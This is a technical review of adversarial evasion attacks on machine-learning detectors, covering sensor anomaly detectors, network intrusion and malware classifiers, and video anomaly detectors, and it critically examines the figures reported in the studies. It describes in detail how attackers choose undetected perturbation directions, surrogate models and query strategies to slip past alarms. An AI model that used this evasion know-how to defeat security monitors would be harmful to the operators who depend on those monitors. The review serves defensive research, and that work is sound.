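With r = 8, the detector flagged 82.8% of random single-channel corruptions at a false-alarm rate of 3.18%. But it was blind to first order on 64.7% of the audited pairs, each consisting of a prediction task and a subset of one to four channels. For these pairs, some small change to the channels shifts the task's output while the residuals stay constant.

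The detector from the earlier two-sensor example has one residual, because it only checks that two readings agree. Suppose an attacker adds b₁ to one reading and b₂ to the other, and a prediction model uses their sum:

residual change: g = b₁ − b₂
task change: f = b₁ + b₂

Raising one reading by 0.3 changes the residual by 0.3, but raising both by 0.3 leaves the residual at zero and shifts the task by 0.6. With two adjustable readings and one linear residual, some combination of changes always goes undetected. Random changes to both readings would have to be almost equal to stay hidden, so even a random test that corrupted several sensors together would seldom find this weakness. Full replay in the water plants worked for a similar reason.

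On the hydraulic rig, the attacker can change a multiplier and an offset on each channel, so three channels give six controls and four give eight. When r is 4 or less, most channel subsets have more controls than there are residuals, and at least 98.9% of the pairs were blind, compared with none when all 85 residuals were used.

Comparing the number of controls with the number of residuals does not explain the result for r = 8, however, because even four channels have only eight controls. In the blind subsets, some residuals must respond to the same combinations of controls as others, or not respond at all. Having as many residuals as the attacker has controls therefore doesn't rule out blind directions.

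The 64.7% is not the success rate of attacks, because a larger change may still raise an alarm, or the attacker may run out of budget before doing any harm. Chebolu and colleagues therefore ran an actual attack on the complete system before they counted a failure.

### Harm without an alarm

Many directions are not completely blind but affect the residuals only weakly. To measure this, Chebolu and colleagues define a visibility margin, the smallest change in the residuals that the attacker must cause to shift the task by one unit:

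Γ = min ‖J b‖, over all b with u · b = 1

Here b is the attacker's change, J is the matrix of slopes relating the residuals to b, and u is the gradient of the task. This version assumes the residuals are on a common scale. The margin is zero if a blind direction affects the task.

Suppose we add a second, weak residual, 0.01 · (b₁ + b₂), to the two-sensor detector. The change (0.5, 0.5) shifts the sum by 1 and the residuals by only 0.01, so the margin is 0.01. The margin would be 1 for a model that used the difference between the readings instead of their sum. The same detector can protect one task well and another hardly at all. For one pair of temperature and vibration sensors on the rig, the margins for the four tasks differed by a factor of about 450.

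The next comparison was between attacks with the same channels, budgets and thresholds. One attack followed the task gradient, the direction in which a small change of a given size does the most harm. It caused the most falsely reassuring errors, but it also raised alarms in at least 94.8% of cases because it didn't take the residuals into account.

In a small variation on the example, the task is 2b₁ + b₂, the single residual is still b₁ − b₂, and the change is limited to an L2 size of 1. An attacker who ignores the residual and follows the task's gradient shifts the task by 2.24 and the residual by 0.45. Raising both readings equally shifts the task by 2.12 and leaves the residual unchanged, so the attacker avoids detection and does only about 5% less harm.

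Chebolu and colleagues measure harm and alarms jointly. Among cases that the model initially got right and the detector accepted, they calculate the share in which the attack causes a falsely reassuring error without an alarm. As with joint recall, evaluators have to count this case by case. The joint measure is needed because ranking attacks by harm alone would put the gradient attack first, although the operator would have had a warning almost every time, and ranking them by alarms alone would favour an attack that changed nothing.

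The margin-based attack caused errors in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, depending on the data split. A generic stealthy attack, which followed the least visible direction without regard to the task, caused errors in 5.1% to 7.3%. On the joint measure, the margin-based attack did better in four of the five splits, mainly at small budgets. At larger budgets, both attacks triggered more alarms and their results converged. The comparison covered only subsets of one or two channels with no exactly blind direction, so it does not show how much harm an attacker could do along blind directions.

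The margin takes about 85 microseconds to compute, roughly a seventieth of the time of one attack, so it is useful for deciding which channels to check first. Ranking channels by margin found a median of four confirmed failures in the first ten checks, compared with none for a random order, but ranking by the size of the task gradient also found four. The margin's main advantage is showing which directions the detector monitors poorly. It predicts harm poorly across different operating states, with a correlation of only −0.075.

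The weakness extends beyond simple linear detectors. The margin-based attack found 24 to 34 vulnerable combinations of task and channels per split for the Graph Deviation Network (GDN) and 24 to 39 for TranAD, a transformer-based detector, although neither detector had an exactly blind direction.

Most of these attacks were white-box. In a grey-box test on 60 pairs of channels, the attacker used surrogates for both the detector and the prediction model. The median harm was 0.155 with full knowledge and between 0.058 and 0.156 with surrogates of the same architecture, some trained on as little as 10% of the data. With a surrogate of a different architecture, it was 0.089. Without the exact parameters, the attacker's median harm ranged from about the same to nearly two thirds lower. The study did not test black-box attackers.

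A defender can remove a blind direction by adding a well-chosen check. In a second experiment, on crop-yield data from five sources, six of the 31 possible subsets of sources were blind and harmful. A direct check on the fertiliser data reduced that number to two, and adding a check on acreage reduced it to zero.

### An attacker who knows the graph

Xaviar and Ardakanian designed BETA (Budgeted Explainability-guided Targeted Attack), a grey-box attack that works through a few sensors around a protected target. The attacker knows the graph and can query the detector, but doesn't know its parameters or training data. The attacker trains a surrogate on the detector's classifications of the target.

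BETA applies an explanation method to the surrogate to find the sensors that most influence how the target is classified. If there are too many, it keeps the best connected ones in the graph. It then uses projected gradient descent to alter their readings by at most 0.1, on a scale where each sensor's normal range runs from 0 to 1.

The tests used GDN and an extension of it called TopoGDN. Two of the three datasets came from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds, with 51 and 127 nodes. The third, SJVAir, came from 41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California, and the researchers added bursts of random noise to the data as anomalies.

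One baseline picked sensors at random and replaced their readings with random values. Another was Nettack, an older attack on graph networks, which the researchers restricted to changing readings. With five altered sensors, the F1 scores were:

| Detector | Dataset | No attack | Random | Nettack | BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | SJVAir | 0.979 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.279 |
| | SWaT | 0.852 | 0.574 | 0.544 | 0.376 |
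| | WADI | 0.790 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.453 |
| TopoGDN | SJVAir | 0.848 | 0.788 | 0.722 | 0.553 |
| | SWaT | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.439 |
| | WADI | 0.905 | 0.803 | 0.773 | 0.556 |

On average, BETA lowered F1 by 50.5 points for GDN and 36.1 for TopoGDN, while the random attack lowered it by 38.0 and 7.9. Testing with only the random attack would therefore have revealed most of the damage to GDN but little of the damage to TopoGDN. BETA did more damage even though it had to stay within 0.1, while the random attack could use a sensor's full range.

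The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, and the difference is larger by this measure. For GDN, the random attack reduced the area by 7.5 points on average, and BETA reduced it by 38.9. Random corruption probably pushed many scores across the fixed threshold while largely preserving their order, whereas BETA made anomalies hard to separate from normal readings at any threshold.

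Tests of two hybrid attacks, each combining part of BETA with part of Nettack, showed that the choice of sensors contributed more to an attack's success than the way their readings were altered. On SJVAir, GDN classified the target correctly 86% of the time without an attack, 50% with one altered sensor and 25% with six. On WADI, altering one sensor lowered the figure only from 90% to 88%, and altering six lowered it to 62%. Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting the target is "entirely ineffective" if the surrounding sensors are unprotected, but the WADI results do not support so strong a claim.

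They also tested a version of BETA that could alter every sensor except the target, to estimate the most the attack could achieve. On SJVAir it left 23% of GDN's verdicts correct, but another table in the paper gives 20% for an attack on six sensors. An attacker who can alter all the sensors can also leave most of them alone, so the 23% is not a true limit.

BETA may hide anomalies or cause false alarms, and F1 does not distinguish between the two, so these results do not give an evasion rate. They also do not show how much knowing the graph helps an attacker, because the study did not include a white-box attacker or a version of BETA with a wrong graph.

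### Five attacks on smart-home detectors

Hadji's (2026) master's thesis at the University of M'sila in Algeria, *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment of GNN-Based Anomaly Detection in Smart Home Environments*, covers more levels of attacker knowledge. Hadji attacked two detectors, GDN and MTAD-GAT. MTAD-GAT lets every sensor influence every other and combines forecast errors with reconstruction errors. Both detectors learned a homeowner's routine from 32 device channels, and Hadji treated a stranger's stay in the house as the anomaly. Each detector flagged 79% of the stranger's time steps at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

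Two of the attacks use only the detector's scores. SimBA changes one randomly chosen reading at a time and keeps the change if the score falls. NES estimates the gradient from pairs of queries, 400 in total for each batch. Hadji also ran a version of BETA and two gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off the detection rate, at two limits on the change to any reading:

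| Attack | GDN, limit 0.005 | MTAD-GAT, limit 0.005 | GDN, limit 0.020 | MTAD-GAT, limit 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 4.15 | 3.89 | Not tested | Not tested |
| NES | 5.90 | 5.03 | Not tested | Not tested |
| BETA, five sensors | 4.80 | 6.10 | 15.40 | 18.80 |
| FGSM | 5.80 | 4.70 | 16.88 | 15.20 |
| PGD | 8.20 | 6.85 | 23.60 | 20.10 |

The thesis concludes that black-box attacks are the least effective, but it ranks each attack by its result at the highest limit tested, which was 0.005 for black-box attacks and 0.020 for the others. At the same limit, NES did slightly better than white-box FGSM against both detectors, and better than BETA against GDN. PGD was the strongest attack throughout.

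GDN was less robust than MTAD-GAT under every attack except BETA, where the order reversed. Hadji explains that the attacker can use MTAD-GAT's attention weights, which determine how strongly sensors influence each other, to choose which sensors to alter. This is plausible, but this version of BETA is closer to a white-box attack limited to five sensors than to a grey-box attack. It reads the attention weights from the target model and computes gradients through it, whereas Xaviar and Ardakanian's attacker had to train a surrogate. BETA's success here therefore doesn't show that an attacker with partial knowledge can do better than one with full knowledge.

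The differences between the detectors at the 0.005 limit are also small, at 0.3 to 1.4 points. Hadji used one random seed and gives no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The thesis mentions random noise among its methods but has no table of results for it. The SimBA results can't replace a random noise test, because SimBA checks the score after every change and discards changes that don't help.

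### Earlier tests on time series and insulin pumps

In 2022, two studies had already compared white-box attacks with attacks through surrogates. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked three detectors with FGSM and PGD. Their abstract reports performance dropping "to as low as 0%", but the lowest F1 score they give for any of the detectors is 0.49. These are the results for PGD:

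| Detector and data | No attack | White-box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, synthetic data | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The surrogate attacks caused a drop 59% to 85% as large as the white-box attacks did. Tariq and colleagues call them black-box, but assume that the attacker can get training data for the surrogate from public sources or by probing. If that is the detector's own training data, the attacker would be grey-box by the car study's definition.

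It is hard to tell whether these F1 scores reflect false alarms or missed anomalies. According to the text, the attacks made MSCRED, a convolutional detector that reconstructs its input, flag everything as an anomaly. That would give a recall of 1, but the table lists 0.5. The 0.5 could be an average over the normal and anomalous classes, but then the precision of about 0.49 fits a detector that flags almost nothing. For MTAD-GAT on the rover data, the main text attributes the failure to false alarms, while the appendix attributes it to missed anomalies. The results show that small changes can disrupt these detectors, but are weak evidence about whether attackers can hide anomalies from them.

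The Korea Aerospace Research Institute was using the third detector, CLMPPCA, to monitor a satellite. White-box PGD produced forecast errors 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as PGD through a surrogate. The plots for this detector clearly show false alarms, with errors above the threshold throughout. The researchers reported the weakness to the detector's developers, who reproduced it. The system was offline when the paper appeared.

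In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) also included random noise. They tested safety monitors for artificial pancreas systems, which measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the insulin supply. Like the chemical-plant detectors, the monitors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, here of safe and unsafe insulin commands. They measured robustness error, the share of verdicts that change under perturbation.

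In the surrogate attack, the attacker could query the monitor, knew its input features, and used FGSM on a surrogate model. The error of LSTM monitors stayed below 0.23 under this attack and was about twice as high under white-box FGSM. The surrogate attack hardly changed the predictions of simpler feed-forward monitors, even though the surrogate was also a feed-forward network.

Random noise changed fewer predictions than white-box FGSM, but in one simulator it still lowered the LSTM monitor's F1 score by 36.8%. In the other, more noise raised the feed-forward monitor's F1 score, probably because it triggered extra alarms in a monitor that had been missing many hazards. The comparison with FGSM is not quite equal, since Zhou and colleagues added noise only to the sensor readings, while FGSM could also alter the insulin commands.

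They also trained monitors with a penalty for contradicting known safety rules, such as the rule that insulin should stop when blood sugar is very low. The penalty reduced robustness error by up to 54.2% on average under FGSM, but only by up to 22.2% under noise. Testing with noise alone would have underestimated the defence's benefit.

More recent defences train against chosen perturbations. *ARTA* (2026) trains a detector together with a generator that looks for the smallest changes over time that raise the anomaly score most, and reports that performance then declines more slowly as noise increases. The TopoGDN results give reason to doubt that a slower decline under noise shows resistance to an informed attacker. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) instead pursues certified robustness, a guarantee that covers every perturbation within a stated limit. It measures that limit with dynamic time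 warping, a distance that allows one series to be stretched in time to match another.

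## Intrusion and malware detectors attacked with and without gradients

The detector that looks most robust under one attack can look weakest under another. Hadji's two smart-home detectors swapped ranks when the attack changed. The effect is stronger in intrusion and malware detectors because many of them are built from decision trees. A decision tree has no useful gradient for an attack to use, but attacks that rely only on the detector's output labels can evade it almost every time.

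### Twelve detectors and twelve attacks

The broadest comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose CARE framework covers four groups of detectors:

- four neural networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a basic feed-forward network), a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer
- logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), two simpler models that also have gradients
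- a single decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many trees
- three ensembles, which combine several networks, several tree models, or some of each

All twelve learned from labelled examples of both harmless and malicious data, so they are classifiers and not anomaly detectors in the strict sense, although they do the same job in a network.

The full results are for CICIDS2017, a network traffic dataset from which the researchers took 19,376 flows with 80 features each. Other tests used malware, Android traffic and spam links on Twitter.

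The basic attacks cover two of CARE's four levels of attacker knowledge. Six use gradients, which requires white-box knowledge. The other six only send queries, which makes them grey-box by CARE's definitions, although the paper later calls three of them black-box.

The query attacks also differ among themselves. ZOO, NES and two similar methods estimate the gradient from small changes in the score. The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump use only verdicts. The table shows the percentage of altered malicious flows that each detector missed:

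| Detector | FGSM (gradient) | ZOO (scores) | NES (scores) | Boundary (verdicts) | HopSkipJump (verdicts) | Strongest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 99.5 | 2.3 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 99.5 |
| Transformer | 97.5 | 2.3 | 55.6 | 65.7 | 68.4 | 98.5 |
| Logistic regression | 6.2 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 39.8 | 98.4 |
| SVM | 97.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Decision tree | Not run | 99.7 | 33.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
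| Random forest | Not run | 13.7 | 37.7 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| XGBoost | Not run | 22.0 | 79.8 | 87.9 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Ensemble of networks | 98.5 | 39.2 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 98.5 |
| Ensemble of trees | Not run | 50.9 | 56.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Mixed ensemble | Not run | 49.8 | 69.0 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 |

The decision tree is more robust than the MLP under NES but less robust under HopSkipJump. The SVM looks almost immune to NES, since the 2.1% evasion rate is about the share of malicious flows it missed without any attack. HopSkipJump, however, evades it nearly every time.

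In tests by Zhang and colleagues, tree models were more vulnerable than deep models to the two verdict-only attacks, but not to every attack that estimates gradients. HopSkipJump, one of the verdict-only attacks, succeeded 98% of the time on average against the three tree models and 73% against the four networks. ZOAda, a method with momentum, was the most effective gradient-estimating attack against the networks, averaging 88% on them but only 54% on the trees. The paper's conclusion that gradient-free attacks break tree models easily, and more easily than deep models, is therefore too broad.

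The detectors barely differ in the last column. Each one, including the two that the table omits, missed between 96.6% and 99.7% of the flows under the attack that was most effective against it. The paper names logistic regression as the most robust model, but two of the gradient attacks evaded it 98.4% of the time.

The four NES success rates for the networks look doubtful. They are 65.63%, 45.63%, 55.63% and 55.63%, and separate measurements would rarely differ by exact multiples of ten percentage points. Small differences between the networks therefore mean little. The HopSkipJump figures do not show this pattern.

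### Why a tree has no useful gradient

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives the same score to every input with the same results. For example, a tree might have a single test, whether a flow sends more than 100 packets per second. If it does, the flow scores 0.9 and the detector flags it. Otherwise, the flow scores 0.1 and passes.

Suppose a decision tree's score jumps only at 100 packets per second, and the attacker's flow sends 130 and scores 0.9. At 129 or 131 the score would be the same, so the slope is zero. A gradient attack multiplies its step by the slope or takes the slope's sign, so it doesn't change the flow. The slope is zero everywhere except at 100, where it is undefined. A random forest averages many such trees, which replaces one large jump with many small ones, but the slope between the jumps is still zero.

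An attacker who sees verdicts can find the detector's boundary without a gradient. If the attacker also knows of a normal flow with 60 packets per second, bisecting between it and the anomalous flow, as in the two-sensor example, locates the boundary to within about four packets per second in four queries. The search takes longer on real detectors because they use many features, but it still relies on the verdict changing somewhere between an anomaly and a normal input.

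An attacker can estimate the slope from scores only if the test step is wide enough to cross a jump. From 130, that takes a step of at least 30. ZOO, which tests one feature at a time, still evaded the single tree 99.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tree may rely on only one feature. In a forest, crossing one split changes only some of the votes, which would explain why ZOO's success rate fell to 13.7% against the forest.

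The jumps also affect how detection falls as the permitted change grows. In CARE's tests, the MLP and the ensemble of networks weakened gradually, while other models changed suddenly at a limit of 0.005.

The "not run" cells therefore don't show robustness. A tester who ran FGSM on the decision tree anyway would probably have recorded a success rate of about 1%, the share of malicious flows the tree already missed. Gradient masking in trained defences can mislead a tester in the same way.

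### When the limit decides the ranking

CARE used two kinds of limit on the attacks. Most attacks could change each feature by at most 0.05 (an L∞ limit). For the Boundary attack, HopSkipJump, DeepFool and JSMA (a gradient attack that alters the few most influential features), the total size of the changes across all features could be at most 1 (an L1 limit). If the features run from 0 to 1, this second limit lets the attacker move one feature across its whole range.

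For logistic regression, the limit probably explains the result. The model adds up the features with fixed weights w, and FGSM is the best possible attack on such a sum under an L∞ limit. The most that each limit allows the attacker to lower the sum is:

L∞ limit of 0.05: 0.05 · Σ |wᵢ|
L1 limit of 1: max |wᵢ|

If one weight is 3 and the other 79 are 0.1 each, the first limit allows a drop of 0.05 × 10.9, or about 0.55, and the second allows a drop of 3. Logistic regression withstood small changes to many features but not a large change to one, which is consistent with a model that has a few dominant weights.

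ZOO evaded the single tree almost every time despite the L∞ limit, so small changes were enough, and NES failed because its search was poor. No attack with the L∞ limit evaded the random forest more than 37.7% of the time. HopSkipJump may have done better against the forest and XGBoost because of its verdict-based search, its different limit, or both.

Forests are also not always easy to evade, as Zaro's exact search proved for one of them. CARE's result applies to the forest and limits that it tested.

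### Surrogates that supply the missing gradient

An attacker can use gradients against a tree-based model by computing them on a neural network and transferring the altered input. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Anthi and colleagues did this with JSMA against a random forest and a single-tree model in an industrial control system. Both models were susceptible.

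Trees can even suffer more than networks from this kind of attack. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, trained a small network as the surrogate and attacked six detectors for electric-vehicle charging stations. The attacker had the training data but knew nothing of the target's design. With changes of up to 0.31 per feature, a gradient attack with momentum had these effects on recall:

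| Detector | Before | After | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 0.921 | 0.685 | 23.6 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 0.892 | 0.655 | 23.7 |
| Random forest | 0.910 | 0.677 | 23.3 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 0.680 | 22.8 |
| MLP | 0.927 | 0.776 | 15.1 |

The MLP did not do worst, even though it resembles the surrogate most. Meskini and colleagues found a sharper decline for trees on a second dataset too, and attribute it there to decision boundaries that are more sensitive to small changes. All six models are again classifiers trained on labels, although they call them "anomaly detection systems". The charging anomalies were also artificial, made by randomly changing 20% of the records.

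CARE's transfer test gave a similar order. Attacks crafted on a surrogate that averaged an MLP and XGBoost evaded XGBoost, the tree ensemble and the mixed ensemble about 60% of the time, but evaded the MLP and the network ensemble less than 10% of the time. Adjusting the balance between the two surrogate models for each target raised the average evasion rate across all targets to more than 50%.

### Training against several attacks

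Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the attack used to test it. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on malicious samples altered by six attacks, and compared three ways of combining the attacks. On the CICIDS2017 data, a detector trained on the average of the six caught 98% of samples altered by five of the attacks, but only 4.9% of those altered by JSMA. A detector trained on whichever attack was strongest for each sample caught only 3.9% of the JSMA samples.

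The third method searched for weights that maximise the joint measure described earlier, the share of samples the detector catches under every attack. The resulting detector caught at least 98.2% of samples under each of the six attacks.

These detectors were also tested against an "adaptive" attack, which adjusts how it mixes the six. In all twelve combinations of training method and dataset, its result matches that of the strongest single attack to the last decimal, so mixing was no more effective than using that attack alone. Because all six attacks also appeared in training, the 98.2% does not show how well the detector would perform against an attack it was not trained on.

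### Detectors that learn only from normal data

No study compares gradient and gradient-free attacks on anomaly detectors in the strict sense as widely as CARE does for classifiers. *Black Box Attacks on Deep Anomaly Detectors* (Kuppa, Grzonkowski et al., 2019) comes closest, covering seven detectors on network traffic but only one kind of attack. The attacker uses the detector's responses to estimate its thresholds and the general shape of normal and anomalous data, which reduces the number of queries needed.

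The seven detectors included an autoencoder, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest, which isolates unusual points with random splits. According to the review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of them. The isolation forest's score, like that of any tree model, changes in jumps, so this result suggests that tree-based anomaly detectors share the weakness of CARE's tree classifiers. However, a single lower bound for all seven does not show how they rank. The same review reports a success rate of 99.99% for an attack by Sharon and colleagues on another isolation forest, an autoencoder and KitNET, a detector made of many small autoencoders.

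Sources disagree about what Kuppa's attacker could see. The paper's title uses the term "black box", but the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the attack grey-box. The 2021 review says it works in "decision-based" settings, which implies that the attacker saw only verdicts, while Vakanski's university lecture *AML in Cybersecurity* (2023) calls it score-based. An evaluator comparing its success rate with CARE's would first have to settle this, since scores and verdicts gave such different results for CARE.

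Attackers can use an autoencoder's gradients. Ennaji and colleagues cite work by Costa and colleagues in which FGSM fooled KitNET by lowering its reconstruction error. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, measured how such an attack depends on the number of features the attacker controls. They trained their autoencoder only on normal data. They call it an intrusion detector, but it monitors the simulated water network of the BATADAL dataset, not network traffic.

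The attack ran white-box projected gradient descent for up to 10,000 steps on each of 407 anomalous samples, with no limit on the size of the change. For each sample, the attacker could change the features with the steepest gradients at the start. The last column of the table is not in the paper and depends on an estimate of the detector's recall before the attack.

| Features the attacker controls | Anomalies still detected | Estimated evasion rate |
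|---|---|---|
| 51 (100%) | 22.7% | 63% |
| 37 (75%) | 24.7% | 59% |
| 25 (50%) | 26.7% | 56% |
| 13 (25%) | 42.1% | 31% |
| 1 (2%) | 60.9% | About 0% |

When the attacker controlled only one feature, 39% of the anomalies went undetected, but the detector must have missed nearly all of these even without the attack. The average successful change was only about 0.000000005, while the smallest step the attack could take was 0.0000001, so at most about one success in 20 could have needed a step. This implies that the detector's original recall was about 61%. Limiting the attacker to half the features reduced the attack's success only a little, and most of the protection came only when the attacker controlled a quarter of them or fewer.

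Some of that protection may be due to a weak attack. On the same dataset, the white-box search by Erba and colleagues used no gradients and reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.35 with only four sensors, a lower recall than gradient descent reached here with 13 features. The comparison is rough because the detectors and simulated anomalies differ. Flatscher and colleagues also report that gradient descent sometimes converged before the error fell below the threshold, even with every feature available.

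Training on altered samples gave contradictory results. With all features under attack, it raised the average change needed for a successful evasion from 0.012 to 0.022 but lowered the share of anomalies still detected from 22.7% to 18.3%. That average covers only successful evasions, so it can rise when the attack starts to succeed on harder samples.

### What the queries cost

CARE does not report how many queries the verdict-only attacks needed to succeed. On images, HopSkipJump needed thousands.

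For network traffic, the best recent figures come from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. Their attack, NetMasquerade, learns only whether the detector blocked each test flow. They ran it on 12 kinds of malicious traffic against six detectors, two of which, Whisper and Kitsune (the system built around KitNET), are anomaly detectors that learn without labelled attacks. The table compares it with random changes to packet timing and with an older attack, Traffic Manipulator, and gives the average share of malicious flows that got through:

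| Detector | Random timing | Traffic Manipulator | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| FlowLens | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| NetBeacon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| MLP on flow statistics | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Kitsune | 0.12 | About 0.80 | 0.92 |

Whisper was the most robust of the six against random timing and the least robust against NetMasquerade. Kitsune was the most robust against NetMasquerade and the least against Traffic Manipulator, which had Kitsune's own feature extractor (the program that turns raw traffic into numbers) and was therefore a grey-box attack on that detector alone. (The 0.80 follows from the improvement that the paper reports over the best earlier attack. The paper's text gives NetMasquerade's success on Kitsune as 0.991, but the 0.92 in its table matches the individual results.)

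When limited to 200 test flows, the attack on NetBeacon reached 35.6% of its final success rate. It reached 70.4% with 500 flows and 88.9% with 1,000, and usually stopped improving between 1,000 and 2,000. When 5% of the feedback was wrong, the success rate fell by only 0.063 on average.

Liu and colleagues argue that this volume is too small to trigger the scanning alarms in commercial products. However, they count all test flows, not how many the detector blocked. If the success rate had been rising and was still only about 35% after 200 flows, the detector probably blocked at least 130 of them. Whether anyone would notice depends on whether the operator reviews blocked traffic.

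Ennaji and colleagues are more sceptical of such attacks and rate the real-world feasibility of querying a detector as low, because it is slow and easy to notice. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) calls querying moderately feasible if the attacker balances stealth against the number of queries.

A defender can also watch for the querying itself. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for suspicious sequences of similar queries to an image classifier. It identified attacks, including Boundary and HopSkipJump, after an average of 20 queries on one set of images and 45 on another. That is far fewer than the 1,000 flows NetMasquerade needed to approach its full success rate. However, ordinary network traffic contains many similar flows, so such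 a monitor might raise more false alarms there.

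## Video and image detectors trained to resist attack

Some designers of video and image detectors build them to resist attack and test them mainly with white-box gradient attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the detector. Black-box tests are still useful when a detector withstands these attacks, because a white-box attack is a search that can stop before it finds the detector's weaknesses. Two detectors that looked robust, one for surveillance video and one for factory images, lost several times as much accuracy in some tests when their designers switched to a better attack.

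### How FrameShield is trained

*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that scores every frame of a surveillance video. The detector learns from both normal and anomalous videos, each labelled only by whether an anomaly, such as a fight or a crash, happens somewhere in it.

Its defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered:

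min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(V + δ, Y; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, V a video, Y its labels and L the training loss. The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed video. The two steps alternate throughout training.

Adversarial training is difficult when each video has only one label. Detectors trained on such labels usually score a video by its highest-scoring part. The gradient then comes only from that part, so the attack used in training barely changes the rest, and the model never learns to resist attacks there. A model trained this way had an AUROC of only 26% to 37% under attack.

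FrameShield gets round the problem by producing labels for short chunks of video:

1. An ordinary detector learns from the whole-video labels. It divides each video into chunks of 16 frames and uses a pre-trained model to compare each chunk with the words "Normal" and "Abnormal".
2. This detector labels the chunks of the anomalous training videos. Some of its labels are wrong, but every chunk of a normal video is certain to be normal.
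3. To offset the wrong labels, the designers create artificial anomalies. They distort the area around a prominent object in a normal video and move the distorted patch along a curved path over the next frames.
4. The final model trains on all of these chunks, with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) for each attack and an L∞ limit of 0.5/255.

That limit is half the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the system has decoded the video, or rely on resizing to average out larger changes. The designers chose this limit because training failed at higher ones. In a trial with exact labels, doubling the limit to 1/255 cut the AUROC on unaltered video from 95.4% to 68.1%.

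### One white-box and two black-box attacks

The main test is a PGD attack with 1,000 steps. The attack raises the scores of normal frames and lowers those of anomalous ones, so a fall in AUROC reflects both false alarms and missed anomalies.

The two black-box attacks, NES and Bandit, see only the scores and estimate the gradient from queries. NES picks random directions uᵢ, moves the input a small distance σ forwards and backwards along each, and compares the two scores:

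gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ · [S(x + σuᵢ) − S(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

Suppose the true gradient is (4, −1, 0). Along the direction (1, 1, 1) the slope is 4 − 1 + 0 = 3, which contributes (3, 3, 3) to the sum. Along (1, −1, 1) the slope is 5, which contributes (5, −5, 5). After these four queries the average is (4, −1, 4), which is correct except for the third input, where it should be 0. Adding the directions (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) brings the average to (4, −1, 0) after eight queries.

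Real attacks pick directions at random, and a chunk of video at the usual 224 × 224 pixels contains about 2.4 million numbers, so their estimates stay rough. Bandit saves queries by starting each estimate from the previous one and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes.

The table gives FrameShield's AUROC in per cent. AutoAttack is the standard set of four attacks, and A³ is a gradient attack that learns better starting points from its earlier successes.

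| Benchmark | Clean | NES | Bandit | PGD | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 97.1 | – | – | 81.3 | – | – |
| ShanghaiTech | 89.5 | – | – | 87.1 | – | – |
| TAD | 85.1 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| UCF-Crime | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| MSAD | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| TAD, anomalous videos only | 50.9 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
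| UCF-Crime, anomalous videos only | 60.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| MSAD, anomalous videos only | 64.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 56.9 |

Adversarial training made the model much more robust to PGD. Without it, the same model scored higher on clean video but fell to between 5% and 9% under attack.

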